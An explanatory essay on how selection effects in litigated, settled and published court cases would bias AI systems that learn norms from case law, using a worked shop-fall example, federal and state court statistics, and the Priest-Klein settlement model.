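# Selection effects in litigated and published cases when AI systems learn norms from case law

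## What court decisions could teach a model about norms

Case law is the body of court decisions that apply legal rules to particular disputes. A judge who decides a case often writes an opinion explaining what happened, which rule governs it and the reasons for the result. In common-law countries such as the United States, later courts treat that opinion as precedent, or authority for deciding similar cases. Large collections of opinions are available in digital form. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions, have proposed using them to teach these systems what a society requires of people.

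The proposal faces a sampling problem that social scientists who study courts have known about for decades. A dispute is a disagreement that could give rise to a legal claim, whether or not anyone files one. Few disputes become decided cases, which a court resolves by judgment or ruling, because most people with a grievance never sue and most of those who sue settle. Decided cases differ systematically from the other disputes, and cases whose opinions reach a database differ systematically from decided cases as a whole. Such a difference between a sample and the population it stands for is called a selection effect. How much harm it does depends on what one wants a model to learn from the cases.

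### Why researchers turned to case law

Companies that build AI systems usually write a document of principles (a "constitution" or "model specification") and train the systems to give answers that fit it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that private firms choose these principles with little public scrutiny and give few concrete examples of how to apply them. They note that the guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" amounts to a handful of short scenarios.

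Kolt and colleagues recommend law as a complement. In a democracy, publicly accountable institutions make the rules through procedures that the public can, at least in principle, observe, and in many settings officials must give reasons for their decisions. Courts also apply the rules to real disputes, so a rule's meaning becomes more specific as precedents accumulate. Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with the law as only a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, because law does not address many questions and contains only a small part of a community's values.

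Case law can enter an AI system at several points. Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, already uses large collections of court opinions. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could add more opinions or repeat the ones they have. Opinions could also supply detailed principles for a model specification, or be stored in a database that the system searches before it acts. Repeating opinions would give case law more weight relative to other text, but it wouldn't change the mix of cases.

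*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) draws a closer parallel between a judge's use of precedent and a model's use of training data. Both the judge and the model extract a pattern from past examples and extend it to a new situation. On this view, cases matter because they specify what a word like "just" means, which an instruction to "be just" would leave to whatever the model absorbed in pretraining. Caputo also sketches a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. A language model would encode past cases, and the classifier would learn from those encodings and the cases' outcomes when a new set of facts leads to liability (legal responsibility for a harm). One could then check whether a judge's ruling fits the trend of earlier rulings. Computer scientists already work on a similar task called legal judgment prediction, in which a program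 reads a description of a case and predicts the court's outcome.

Neither Kolt and colleagues nor Caputo treats selection as a problem to solve. Kolt and colleagues list nine open questions for their field, including the ambiguity of law, the standing of unjust laws and the risk that developers will game the measurements, but none concerns how a dispute comes to be decided. Caputo touches on the subject in one sentence, while explaining the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear meaning and a vague edge. Caputo writes that people mostly apply rules in the clear core, while the contentious cases often lie at the edge, which is why the parties disagreed enough to go to court.

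That sentence describes a large selection effect, which Caputo does not address when he proposes the classifier. He also argues that foundation models are majoritarian, meaning that the majority of the training data on a subject shapes how a model handles that subject unless later training changes this. If most decided cases lie at the edge of a rule, a model that learns the rule from them could come to treat the edge as normal. Kolt and colleagues value case law because it comes from real disputes, but that origin also makes it unrepresentative.

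### Four things one might want to infer

"Learning norms from cases" covers several different inferences, and one can be valid when another is not. Cases about customers who slip on wet shop floors can illustrate this. They fall under the law of negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

The decision standard is the legal line between conduct that leads to liability and conduct that does not. For the shop, it determines how long a spill may stay on the floor before the owner has to pay for a customer's broken wrist. An AI system that manages a shop, or advises someone who does, needs to know this standard to tell permitted conduct from forbidden conduct.

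How often conduct breaches a norm is a separate question from what the norm requires. For example, some share of the falls in shops each year happen because the owner was careless. That share is a base rate, the proportion of a population that has some feature. A system that must judge whether a shop was probably at fault for a fall before it has the details relies on a base rate, even if its designers never thought about one.

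Court decisions could also teach a model what people ordinarily do, such as how often shops inspect their floors, whether they put out warning signs, and what a customer can expect. But most of this conduct is routine, lies far from the decision standard, and seldom produces a decided case. Ordinary conduct can also differ from what the law demands. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers write many laws expecting partial enforcement, and that an autonomous vehicle that obeyed every traffic law perfectly might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers implicitly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency.

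Finally, one might want to know how contested a norm is. On some questions nearly every informed person agrees about what the shop should have done, and on others they disagree. A system needs some measure of this agreement to decide when to act with confidence and when to ask somebody.

Court records serve some of these purposes better than others. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whose 1984 article shaped later research on the selection of disputes, wrote that appellate cases (those that a higher court reviews) give the most direct view of how legal doctrine develops and may show which disputes courts find troublesome, but reveal very little about how legal rules affect people's behaviour. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, a 1990 article by Siegelman and Donohue on employment discrimination suits, quotes this passage and extends the concern to the published opinions of trial courts,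 which cover only about a fifth of the suits studied.

Priest and Klein's remark provides a rough way to sort the four inferences. Cases are good evidence of the decision standard and poor evidence of ordinary behaviour. They are mixed evidence of contestedness, since opinions can show which questions people dispute but not how much of the norm's everyday application involves those questions.

### Two kinds of selection

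A small sample can still be representative. If every dispute had the same chance of ending in a decision, the decided cases would be a random sample, and a few hundred would be enough to estimate most simple proportions to within about five percentage points. The sample becomes distorted when some kinds of dispute are more likely than others to end in a decision.

Let X be the facts of an incident. Let Y equal 1 if a court applying the law to the incident would find the defendant liable, and 0 if it would not. Y has a value even for incidents that no court ever hears. Let S equal 1 if the incident is in the corpus, the collection of legal texts on which a model trains, and 0 otherwise. The inclusion probability, P(S = 1 | X, Y), is the chance that an incident with given facts and a given outcome enters the corpus. A quantity is subject to a selection effect when its value among incidents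 with S = 1 differs from its value among all incidents.

For the link between facts and outcomes, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) × P(S = 1 | X = x, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | X = x).

Suppose first that inclusion depends only on the facts. Two incidents with the same facts then have the same chance of entering the corpus, whichever way a court would decide them. The numerator and denominator of the last fraction are equal, the fraction is 1, and the chance of liability given the facts is the same in the corpus as in the world. The mix of facts does change, because

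P(X = x | S = 1) = P(X = x) × P(S = 1 | X = x) / P(S = 1),

so any set of facts with an above-average chance of inclusion is over-represented. This is selection on the facts. It distorts how often one meets each kind of case and leaves alone what happens in a case of that kind.

Selection on the outcome is different. Here two incidents with identical facts have different chances of inclusion because a court would decide, or did decide, them differently. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the chance of liability divided by the chance of no liability. For given facts x,

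odds of liability in the corpus = odds of liability in the world × r(x),

where r(x) is the inclusion probability of incidents with those facts that lead to liability, divided by the inclusion probability of those that do not. When r(x) is 1, selection works on the facts alone. When it is anything else, the corpus misstates the very relation that a model would try to learn from it.

### Ten thousand incidents

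An invented example of 10,000 falls in shops shows how much selection weakens each of the four inferences. In 7,000 of the falls, the owner was clearly careful, and any court would find no liability. In 2,000, the owner was clearly careless, and any court would find liability. The remaining 1,000 are close cases, with facts so near the decision standard that informed people can disagree about the outcome, and courts would find liability in half of them. Courts end up deciding 1% of the clear incidents but 20% of the close ones, because each side in a close case has some reason to expect to win.

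| Kind of incident | Incidents | Liable under the law | Decided cases | Found liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly careful | 7,000 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Close | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Clearly careless | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) | 290 | 120 (41%) |

Selection here depends only on the facts, because every incident within a row has the same chance of a decision. It therefore doesn't distort the decision standard. Among the decided cases, as in the population, no clearly careful owner is liable, half of the owners in close cases are, and every clearly careless owner is.

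A corpus full of close cases is better for finding the line between liability and no liability than a representative corpus of the same size. A random sample of 290 incidents would contain about 29 close ones, enough to estimate the rate of liability among close cases only to within about 18 percentage points either way. The 200 close cases that courts decided narrow that margin to about 7 points. In a related suggestion for alignment work, Caputo proposes that a language model generate edge cases of a principle such as fairness and that people say which of them count as applications of it.

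In a system of precedent, courts partly make the legal standard out of the cases that reach them. Siegelman and Donohue cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the United States Supreme Court held that a seemingly neutral job requirement can be discriminatory if it disqualifies a disproportionate number of black applicants. The company had admitted to discriminating before 1965 and had introduced the disputed practices on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. Siegelman and Donohue observe that if Willie Griggs had settled, the Court might never have faced facts like these, and different facts might have produced a far less important doctrine. A model that aims only to learn current law makes no mistake in learning the *Griggs* rule, but anyone who reads the rule as a society's considered view of fairness at work should bear in mind how much depended on one plaintiff's refusal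 to settle.

The other three inferences are less reliable. Courts find liability in 41% of the decided cases, while the true share among the incidents is 25%. The 41% is the win rate, the share of decided cases that plaintiffs (the people who sue) win, and it is not a reliable measure of how often defendants misbehave. Siegelman and Donohue report from their related research that in real employment discrimination suits, plaintiffs' win rate varied with the unemployment rate at the time of filing, as did the number of suits and the share that settled. Unemployment is not part of the legal test for discrimination. Employers may well behave differently in a recession, but we cannot use the win rate alone to separate a change in their conduct from a change in who sues and who settles.

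The decided cases represent ordinary conduct even less accurately. Clearly careful owners are involved in 70% of the incidents but only 24% of the decided cases. An analyst with data on all 10,000 incidents would still know little about routine conduct, because the data would include only occasions when somebody fell. They would leave out all the times an employee mopped up a spill and nothing happened.

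Selection most distorts how contested the duty to keep floors safe appears. Close cases are 10% of the incidents but 69% of the decided cases, so a reader who treated the decided cases as representative would conclude that the duty is doubtful in more than two-thirds of incidents. A model could predict each of the 290 outcomes as well as the facts allow and still, when asked about shops in general, overstate how often owners are at fault and how much people disagree about what owners owe their customers. Its score on a test set of decided cases would not reveal these errors, because the test cases would have been selected in the same way.

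### When the outcome decides what enters the corpus

If a publisher prints every finding of liability but only half of the findings of no liability, the 290 decisions shrink to a corpus of 205. Among the close cases, 100 findings of liability and 50 findings of no liability remain, so owners appear liable in 67% of them instead of 50%. In the odds formula, the true odds are one to one and r(x) is 2, so the odds in the corpus are two to one. The rates in the two clear categories don't change, because all the cases in each category have the same outcome and selective publication can only reduce their number. The link between facts and outcomes is therefore distorted only in the close cases, which are the ones that show where the standard lies.

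A model that learned from this corpus would set too strict a standard and recommend precautions that the law does not require. Ten times as many decisions would not help, because they would give 1,000 findings of liability against 500, which is the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. If r(x) has the same value for all facts, the odds of liability rise by one common multiple, so the corpus still ranks incidents correctly by how likely they are to lead to liability but overstates that likelihood. If the publisher's habits vary with the subject of the case, the ranking can be wrong too.

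Whether a filter works on the facts or on the outcome also depends on what the text records. Suppose that in the original 1,000 close incidents, the manager had sent an email admitting that she knew about the spill in 200 of the 500 where the owner is liable. Lawyers on both sides see the email, so 99% of these disputes settle and only two reach a decision. The other 800 close incidents still reach a decision 20% of the time. Courts then find liability in 62 close cases and no liability in 100, a liability rate of 38%.

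The parties in this variant reacted to a fact, the email, and their choices depended on the outcome only through it. If every description in the corpus stated whether such an email existed, the decided cases would again show the correct relationship between facts and outcomes, because owners are liable in 37.5% of close incidents without an email, both in the population and among those cases. If the descriptions omit the email, the close incidents look similar, but many of the plaintiffs' strongest are missing. A reader cannot distinguish this from selection on the outcome, and a model would draw the line too leniently.

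Much therefore depends on how fully opinions report the facts. Caputo is optimistic, and describes their long factual passages, which contain much more than the decision needs, as a reservoir of context for later comparisons. But a judge can record only what the parties put before the court, and she writes the account knowing how the case will come out. Some reasons lawyers settle, such as a witness who makes a poor impression or a client who is short of money, may never appear in the opinion.

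One way around the difficulty is to construct the cases. Caputo describes how a group at the University of Washington, with whom he has since begun to collaborate, did this. The group took seed cases from a legal advice forum on Reddit and from existing case studies, and asked legal experts which facts would change their view of how an AI system should respond. A language model then varied those facts, for instance by changing a person's age, and members of the public judged the resulting cases. Constructed cases can state every relevant fact, and the designers choose how many of each kind to include. Some selection remains, because the seeds come partly from people who thought their problem was worth posting about. A more serious problem is that the verdicts no longer come from courts, so they lack much of the public authority that made case law attractive.

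The designers of a constructed repository know their inclusion probabilities because they set them. Nobody supplies these probabilities for real court decisions, and the opinions do not contain them. If the first example had 70,000 clearly careful incidents instead of 7,000, and one in a thousand of them ended in a decision instead of one in a hundred, the courts would still have decided 70 such cases. The 290 cases would look the same and the win rate would still be 41%, but the true rate of liability would be 3.4% instead of 25%. Someone who knew the inclusion probabilities could undo the distortion by reweighting the cases. Without them, telling which of the two populations the cases came from requires a count of the disputes that never reached a decision, which the 290 opinions do not provide.

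## Counting the disputes that never reach a decision

No single dataset tracks disputes from injury to final judgment. American courts count the cases that end each year, and a few surveys have counted grievances that never became cases, but these counts come from different decades and places. Together they still show roughly at which stages disputes drop out, and the people who drop out at one stage often differ from those who drop out at the next.

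### Before anyone files a case

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, gives the standard account of how disputes begin. An injured person first has to notice the harm (naming), then hold somebody responsible for it (blaming), and then ask that person or firm for a remedy (claiming). A worker with a chronic cough may never connect it with the dust in the factory. She may make the connection but consider it bad luck, or she may blame her employer but keep quiet because she needs the job.

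Richard Miller and Austin Sarat surveyed about 5,000 households in five federal court districts for *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980). They asked about recent problems involving $1,000 or more and counted how many reached the later stages of a dispute. Researchers usually draw the results as a pyramid, with all the grievances at the base and the few that reached court at the top.

| Per 1,000 grievances | All kinds | Personal injury | Discrimination |
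|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim | 718 | 857 | 294 |
| Met resistance from the other side | 449 | 201 | 216 |
| Used a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 |
| Filed a case | 50 | 38 | 8 |

Injury and discrimination both produce few court cases, but for different reasons. Most injured people in the survey made a claim, and most of those who claimed met no resistance, presumably because an insurer paid. The injuries missing from the court record therefore include many where fault was plain. With discrimination, about 700 people in every 1,000 never complained to the other side. The court record therefore omits the experience of people who thought a complaint would be useless or would get them fired, and the conduct they would have complained about.

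A survey can only count harms that people have already recognized. A rejected job applicant who never learns who was hired instead has nothing to report in a survey. Medical researchers avoided this problem by looking for the harm themselves. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), Localio and colleagues matched malpractice claims against the hospital records of some 30,000 patients treated in New York in 1984. Reviewers had judged from the records that negligence injured 280 of the patients, of whom eight filed a claim.

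All of these counts are more than thirty years old, and people may be more or less willing to make claims today. But the gap between grievances and court cases is so wide that most grievances would stay out of court even if that willingness had changed a lot.

### What happens to a case in federal court

The official numbers are much better once a case has been filed, at least for the federal courts. Litigants filed 359,059 civil cases in the federal district courts in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* gives the fullest breakdown of how cases end. Of the 407,379 cases that ended in the year to September 2025, 60,674 (15%) ended without any court action. Another 318,461 (78%) ended after some court action but before the pretrial stage, and 26,563 ended during or after that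 stage. Only 1,681 cases (0.4%) reached trial.

Trials were more common in 1990, when the same courts finished 213,429 cases and 9,263 of them (4.3%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The courts now finish nearly twice as many cases with 82% fewer trials. In a corpus that spans those decades, the older trials are therefore a less selective sample of finished cases than the recent ones.

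Part of the recent fall is an artefact of mass litigation. One category, personal injury suits between citizens of different states, accounts for 162,125 of the 2025 terminations but only 115 of the trials. Many of these suits probably belong to large groups of near-identical claims that one judge handles together. The largest such group in history, according to CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*, was the military earplug litigation. Without this category, the trial rate rises, but only to 0.64%.

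The trial rate also varies widely by subject. Of 289 patent cases over generic drugs, 18 (6.2%) reached trial. In the main category of personal injury suits over health care and pharmaceuticals, one case out of 13,617 did. Trials therefore reveal far more about patent disputes between drug companies than about what those companies owe patients injured by their products. In the largest category of employment discrimination suits, 98 of 10,185 cases reached trial. The rate also varies by district. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken* puts it at 2.5% in Delaware and 0.2% in neighbouring New Jersey.

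A case can produce an opinion without a trial. Judges dismiss claims that would fail even if everything the plaintiff alleged were true, and they grant summary judgment when the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to resolve. A collection of federal opinions is therefore much larger than the number of trials would suggest, but many of its opinions never establish what happened. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) cites a 2009 report which found that many cases settle shortly after a judge refuses to dismiss them or to grant summary judgment. From such a refusal, a model can learn what the plaintiff alleged and that the allegations could amount to a breach of the law, but not whether they were true, because the parties settled before anyone decided.

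### Why the settlement rate is not one minus the trial rate

A case can end without either a trial or a settlement. Alexander and colleagues trace the popular claim that 95% of civil cases settle to studies that subtracted trials from filings and called the remainder "settlement". Priest and Klein made the same inference in 1984. They had evidence of a trial rate of about 1% and concluded that 99% of disputes settled, as Klerman and Lee recount in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

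The subtraction leaves out every other way a case can end. A filed case can end in a trial, a ruling on a motion, a default judgment (which a plaintiff wins because the defendant never responds), a dismissal because the plaintiff gave up or made a procedural mistake, a transfer to another court, or a settlement. Subtracting the rates of all the other outcomes leaves the settlement rate.

In 2009, Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated the settlement rate in two federal districts more carefully and got about two-thirds, with wide variation between kinds of case. Klerman and Lee consider this the better estimate for the United States. For other countries, they rely on Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman (2022), who report that settlement rates in the largest economies outside the United States are often 20% or lower.

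These corrections matter to anyone assembling a corpus. If 99% of filed cases settled, the remaining 1% would be very unusual. If two-thirds settle, a third end some other way, and the courts see many more ordinary disputes than Priest and Klein supposed. Where only a fifth settle, judges decide many routine cases. A developer who pools opinions from several countries therefore mixes samples in which disputes had very different chances of being included, and a type of conduct may look more contentious in one country only because its easy cases settle there.

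Even a careful count of settlements depends on how settlement is defined. Alexander and colleagues trained machine-learning models on 11 million entries from federal dockets, the courts' running records of filings and orders, to detect when the parties had resolved a case themselves. They found a resolution of this kind in about 57% of cases. That figure includes partial resolutions, in which a plaintiff settles with one defendant or drops one claim but continues to litigate the rest. The main federal database misses many of these because it allows only one outcome per case. The models found almost 40,000 resolutions that were missing from the database.

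Partial settlements change what an opinion contains. Suppose a customer who slipped on a wet floor sues both the shop and its cleaning contractor, and the contractor settles. The opinion may then deal only with the shop's duties, and a reader would learn little about what the law expects of contractors, even if the contractor was more careless than the shop.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure. Its sample, built for outcome prediction, contains 102,721 federal and state cases from twelve states, filed between 1996 and 2022. Of these cases, 34% settled, plaintiffs won 22% and plaintiffs lost 44%. The study counts a settlement only when the record identifies one, and it treats a dismissal that ends the case as a loss for the plaintiff. Settling parties often file only a notice of voluntary dismissal, so some of those losses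 may be settlements in which the plaintiff was paid.

Most work on legal judgment prediction avoids this problem by leaving out settled cases. Lera and colleagues point out that the task is usually to predict whether judgment goes to the plaintiff or the defendant. Excluding settlements would discard a third of their sample and give plaintiffs a win rate of 33% in the remaining cases (22 out of 66). That rate omits plaintiffs who settled, even though Eisenberg and Lanvers concluded that settlement is the most common way for a plaintiff to succeed.

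### State courts and the defendants who never answer

State courts handle most American civil litigation, and their cases are very different from those in a law school textbook. The most detailed count, from 2013, is by the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves these courts. The Center examined 925,344 cases from ten urban counties, about 5% of the national caseload, according to the State Justice Institute's *New Report on the Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*. Debt collection, landlord and tenant disputes and small claims made up 60% of the cases, according to the Center's *Caseload Highlights*. Three-quarters of the judgments were for $5,200 or less.

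Slides from the National Center for State Courts' *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* show that 35% of cases ended in dismissal, 26% in a judgment of unspecified type, 20% in default judgment, 10% in settlement and 1% in summary judgment. Another 4% ended in a trial, directed verdict or arbitration decision. Counting every case outside that 4% as settled would give a settlement rate of 96%, compared with the recorded 10%. The true rate is probably higher than 10% because some dismissals follow settlements that weren't recorded, but even if all of them did, the rate would be only 45%, plus any settlements among the unspecified judgments.

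Trials and summary judgments together make up about 5% of these cases. At Miller and Sarat's rate of 50 filings per 1,000 grievances, two or three grievances per 1,000 would reach a contested decision. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because their survey left out small problems, which make up most of the state caseload.

Defaults are awkward to count as decided cases because the court normally hears only the plaintiff's side. Some defendants stay away because they owe the money and have no defence. Others never received the papers, did not understand them or could not take a day off work, and some of these had a good defence, such as that the debt was too old to enforce or belonged to someone else. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that more than 70% of debt collection suits ended in default in places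 with data.

Default judgments can mislead a model in two opposite ways. A corpus of opinions omits nearly all of them, because a judge has no reason to write an opinion when the defendant defaults, and the defendants left out are mostly debtors and tenants without lawyers. A corpus of docket outcomes includes these cases, but it makes debt collectors appear to be right almost every time. Neither corpus shows how often the defendant owed the debt. In the notation of the shop example, the court has entered a judgment of liability without anyone finding out whether Y is 1.

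State court records are also too poor to settle such questions by counting. The National Center for State Courts (2015) explains that courts have traditionally cared more about whether an enforceable judgment exists than about who won it, and that some courts count a reopened case as a new one. Welsh, in *But Is It Good*, found that only a minority of state court systems and federal districts report settlements, and that the ones reporting them use no consistent scheme. For most state courts, then, a researcher cannot look up the inclusion probability of an ordinary debt or eviction case and would have to collect the dockets and calculate it.

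### Guilty pleas

Most federal criminal cases also end without a verdict. In the year to September 2025, federal courts disposed of the cases of 82,042 defendants, according to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense*. Of these defendants, 75,151 (92%) pleaded guilty, and courts dismissed the charges against another 5,336. Judges and juries reached verdicts on the remaining 1,555 (1.9%) and acquitted 192 of them.

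The better-known figure of 97.7% in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* is higher because it covers only people who were sentenced, which excludes everyone whose case ended in dismissal or acquittal. The Commission's data also show that about a quarter of those sentenced for murder had gone to trial, compared with 0.3% of those sentenced for immigration offences. Immigration defendants were 41% of the federal defendants that U.S. Courts counted but only 5% of those who went to trial. Trials therefore provide a model with many murder cases but very few immigration cases, even though immigration is the offence that federal courts punish most often.

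A guilty plea leaves a fuller record than a civil settlement, because it produces a conviction and usually a short statement of what the defendant did. But prosecution and defence negotiate the charge and the statement, so the recorded offence may be milder than the conduct. The plea also removes arguments that would have shown the limits of the rule, such as whether the defendant acted in self-defence or whether the police had the right to search the car. Some innocent people also plead guilty because the sentence offered is much shorter than the one they risk at trial, and their cases enter the record as examples of the crime.

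### Disputes that leave the courts by contract

Mandatory arbitration can keep a dispute from ever getting a docket, which even a dismissed or defaulted case has. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge. It is mandatory when a company makes customers or employees agree to it in advance, usually in a standard contract. The Supreme Court upheld mandatory arbitration clauses that also rule out group claims, for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Alexander Colvin estimated in *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018) that mandatory arbitration clauses covered 56% of nonunion private-sector workers, about 60 million people, and were most common in low-wage workplaces.

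For these workers, the chance that an ordinary pay or discrimination dispute leads to a court opinion is close to zero, whatever the facts. Most forms of selection leave some examples of each kind of case, which an analyst could weight more heavily, but here there may be none. The employment cases that do reach court come disproportionately from workplaces without an arbitration clause, and those employers may not treat people the way the others do. Publishing every arbitration award would only partly fill the gap, since an earlier study by Colvin, which Alexander and colleagues cite, found that 59% of employment arbitrations settled.

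The share of disputes that reach a decision also changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. In 2022 Congress gave people who allege sexual harassment or assault the right to refuse arbitration under clauses they had already signed. If harassment opinions become more common as a result, a model that uses the number of opinions to measure behaviour would show an increase in harassment itself.

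Confidential settlements depend much more on the facts. A company pays the claimant, who promises in return not to discuss what happened. If they settle before a lawsuit is filed, the public record contains nothing. If they settle afterwards, the docket shows a dismissal and perhaps a complaint whose allegations no court tested. Defendants with something serious to hide have the most reason to pay for silence, so the missing cases probably include many of the worst. A manager who harasses ten employees over ten years, each of whom signs such an agreement, may not appear in any opinion. If an eleventh employee sues, the federal rules of evidence stop her from using the earlier settlements to prove that her own claim is valid.

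Researchers occasionally get access to confidential settlement records. Lawyers in New York City who work for a share of the winnings file confidential closing statements that give the amount of each settlement. Klerman and Lee describe a study they both worked on that used these statements. Researchers can use them to compare settlement payments with trial awards, but the statements were not written to explain what the defendant did wrong.

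### Repeat players choose their cases

Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that how often a party goes to court shapes how it behaves there. His "repeat players", such as insurers, banks and large landlords, have many similar cases and expect many more. A "one-shotter", a person in the only lawsuit of her life, cares about winning that case or getting a decent sum for it. A repeat player also cares about the rule that will govern its later cases. It can afford to overpay to settle a dispute that might produce a bad precedent, and to spend more on litigating a dispute than the dispute is worth when the facts are favourable and a good precedent is likely.

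Suppose an insurer faces 100 claims that look alike on paper, and courts would find for the claimant in 50 of them. The insurer's lawyers know more than the paper shows, so they can identify 40 of the 50 claims the insurer would lose. They pay those claimants in full and take the other 60 claims to judgment, where the courts find for the insurer 50 times and for the claimant 10 times. The odds of liability are one to one across all 100 claims but one to five among the 60 decisions. Even if all 60 decisions are correct, a model trained on them would classify the next claimant's case as weak.

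The advantage depends on being able to tell good cases from bad ones and having the money to act on that judgement, and claimants sometimes have both. Unions and civil rights organisations are also repeat players, and they choose test cases that could produce the law they want. However, Lera and colleagues note that in ordinary state court cases the frequent litigant is often a company with many claims, and the person on the other side has no lawyer. Alexander and colleagues also cite a 1997 study by Eisenberg and Henry Farber, which found that individual defendants are more likely to settle than organisations are. A corpus of decided cases will then contain more of the defences that organisations pressed and fewer of those that individuals gave up because they could not afford to litigate.

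## Modelling which disputes settle

The insurer in the last example could pay off the claims it would lose because its lawyers knew more than the paper record showed. Parties can also fail to settle when neither knows more than the other and both are unsure. Economists have modelled settlement in both situations. Models in which both sides are unsure predict that the disputes reaching trial are mostly close cases, while models in which one side has private information predict that they are mostly cases that favour that side, including some that are not close.

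### Disputes on a line

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. When a customer slips on a spill in a shop, the position could be the number of minutes the spill had been on the floor. Call this number y, and suppose the law gives the owner 20 minutes to clean up, so that the decision standard, y₀, is 20. A customer who goes to trial wins if y is at least y₀ and loses otherwise, so anyone who knew y exactly could predict the outcome with certainty.

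Neither side knows y. The customer estimates it as y + e and the owner as y + f. The errors e and f are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If σ is 5 minutes, each side's estimate falls within 5 minutes of the truth about two-thirds of the time.

The customer knows that her estimate may be wrong, so she converts it into a probability of winning:

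p = Φ((y + e − y₀)/σ).

The owner does the same with his own estimate. His figure is also the probability that the customer wins:

d = Φ((y + f − y₀)/σ).

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50%.

Let J be the damages that the owner pays if he loses, C the two sides' combined costs of a trial, and S their combined costs of settling. The customer will accept any settlement of at least pJ, minus her part of C, plus her part of S. The owner will pay at most dJ, plus his part of C, minus his part of S. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no settlement suits both of them and they go to trial. Rearranging gives the condition for a trial:

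p − d > (C − S)/J.

William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed this condition in the early 1970s. A case goes to trial only if the customer rates her chances higher than the owner does, by enough to outweigh the money a settlement would save. Priest and Klein added the line, which shows where such disagreements arise.

Klerman and Lee illustrate the point with two disagreements of the same size. In the shop example, let σ be 5 minutes. Suppose first that the customer thinks the spill was there for 20 minutes and the owner thinks 15. Her estimate is exactly at the standard, so p is 50%. His is one standard deviation below it, so d is 16%, and the gap is 34 percentage points. Now suppose she thinks 10 minutes and he thinks 5. They still disagree by 5 minutes, but p is about 2% and d is about 0.1%, so the gap is only about 2 points.

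If damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $15,000 and a settlement costs each side $2,500, the threshold (C − S)/J is 25%. When the estimates are 20 and 15 minutes, the customer wants at least $37,500 to settle and the owner will pay at most about $28,500, so they go to trial. When the estimates are 10 and 5 minutes, the customer expects to lose money at trial and the owner would pay up to about $12,600 to avoid one, so they settle.

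The errors differ from dispute to dispute, so even a dispute exactly on the standard often settles. With a threshold of 25 points, it has a 28% chance of going to trial. On either side of the standard, the chance falls to about 20% at one standard deviation, 7% at two and 1% at three.

For a corpus of trials, these figures are the inclusion probabilities. They depend only on y, so this is selection on the facts. It doesn't bias estimates of the decision standard as long as the opinions report how long the spill was there.

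### Why plaintiffs might win half of all trials

If both sides' errors are small, almost all trials come from a narrow band around the standard, which contains about as many disputes above the standard as below it. Plaintiffs then win about half of the trials, whatever share they would have won if every dispute had gone to trial.

Suppose falls become steadily rarer as the spill gets older, and none happens after 45 minutes. If every fall led to a trial, customers would win 31% of the trials. When σ is 5 minutes, about 10% of the disputes go to trial and customers win 41% of those. When σ is 1 minute, about 2% go to trial and customers win 48%. With no errors, no dispute would go to trial, so there would be no win rate.

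Priest and Klein supported their predictions with graphs and simulations but did not prove them. Lee and Klerman (2016) supplied proofs more than thirty years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*. The table lists the five main hypotheses and how each has fared.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Standing under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes | True |
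| Fifty-percent limit | As the sides' errors approach zero, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | True if the stakes are equal |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if errors are small; otherwise it depends on the mix of disputes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | True as errors approach zero |
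| No inferences | The win rate reveals nothing about the law or the courts | False in general |

The proofs for trial selection, the fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes need only mild assumptions. The distribution of disputes must be continuous and bounded, with some disputes everywhere on the line, and the errors need not even be normal. The fifty-percent bias is more fragile. When errors are large, Lee and Klerman prove it only for a distribution that is symmetric and log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak and tails that thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. (The no-inferences hypothesis is the subject of a separate article, which comes up below.)

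Stakes are unequal when the loser of a case would lose more or less than the winner would gain. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may also lose its reputation. A patent holder may have more at stake than the firm it sues, because a judgment that the patent is invalid would prevent the holder from suing anyone else over it.

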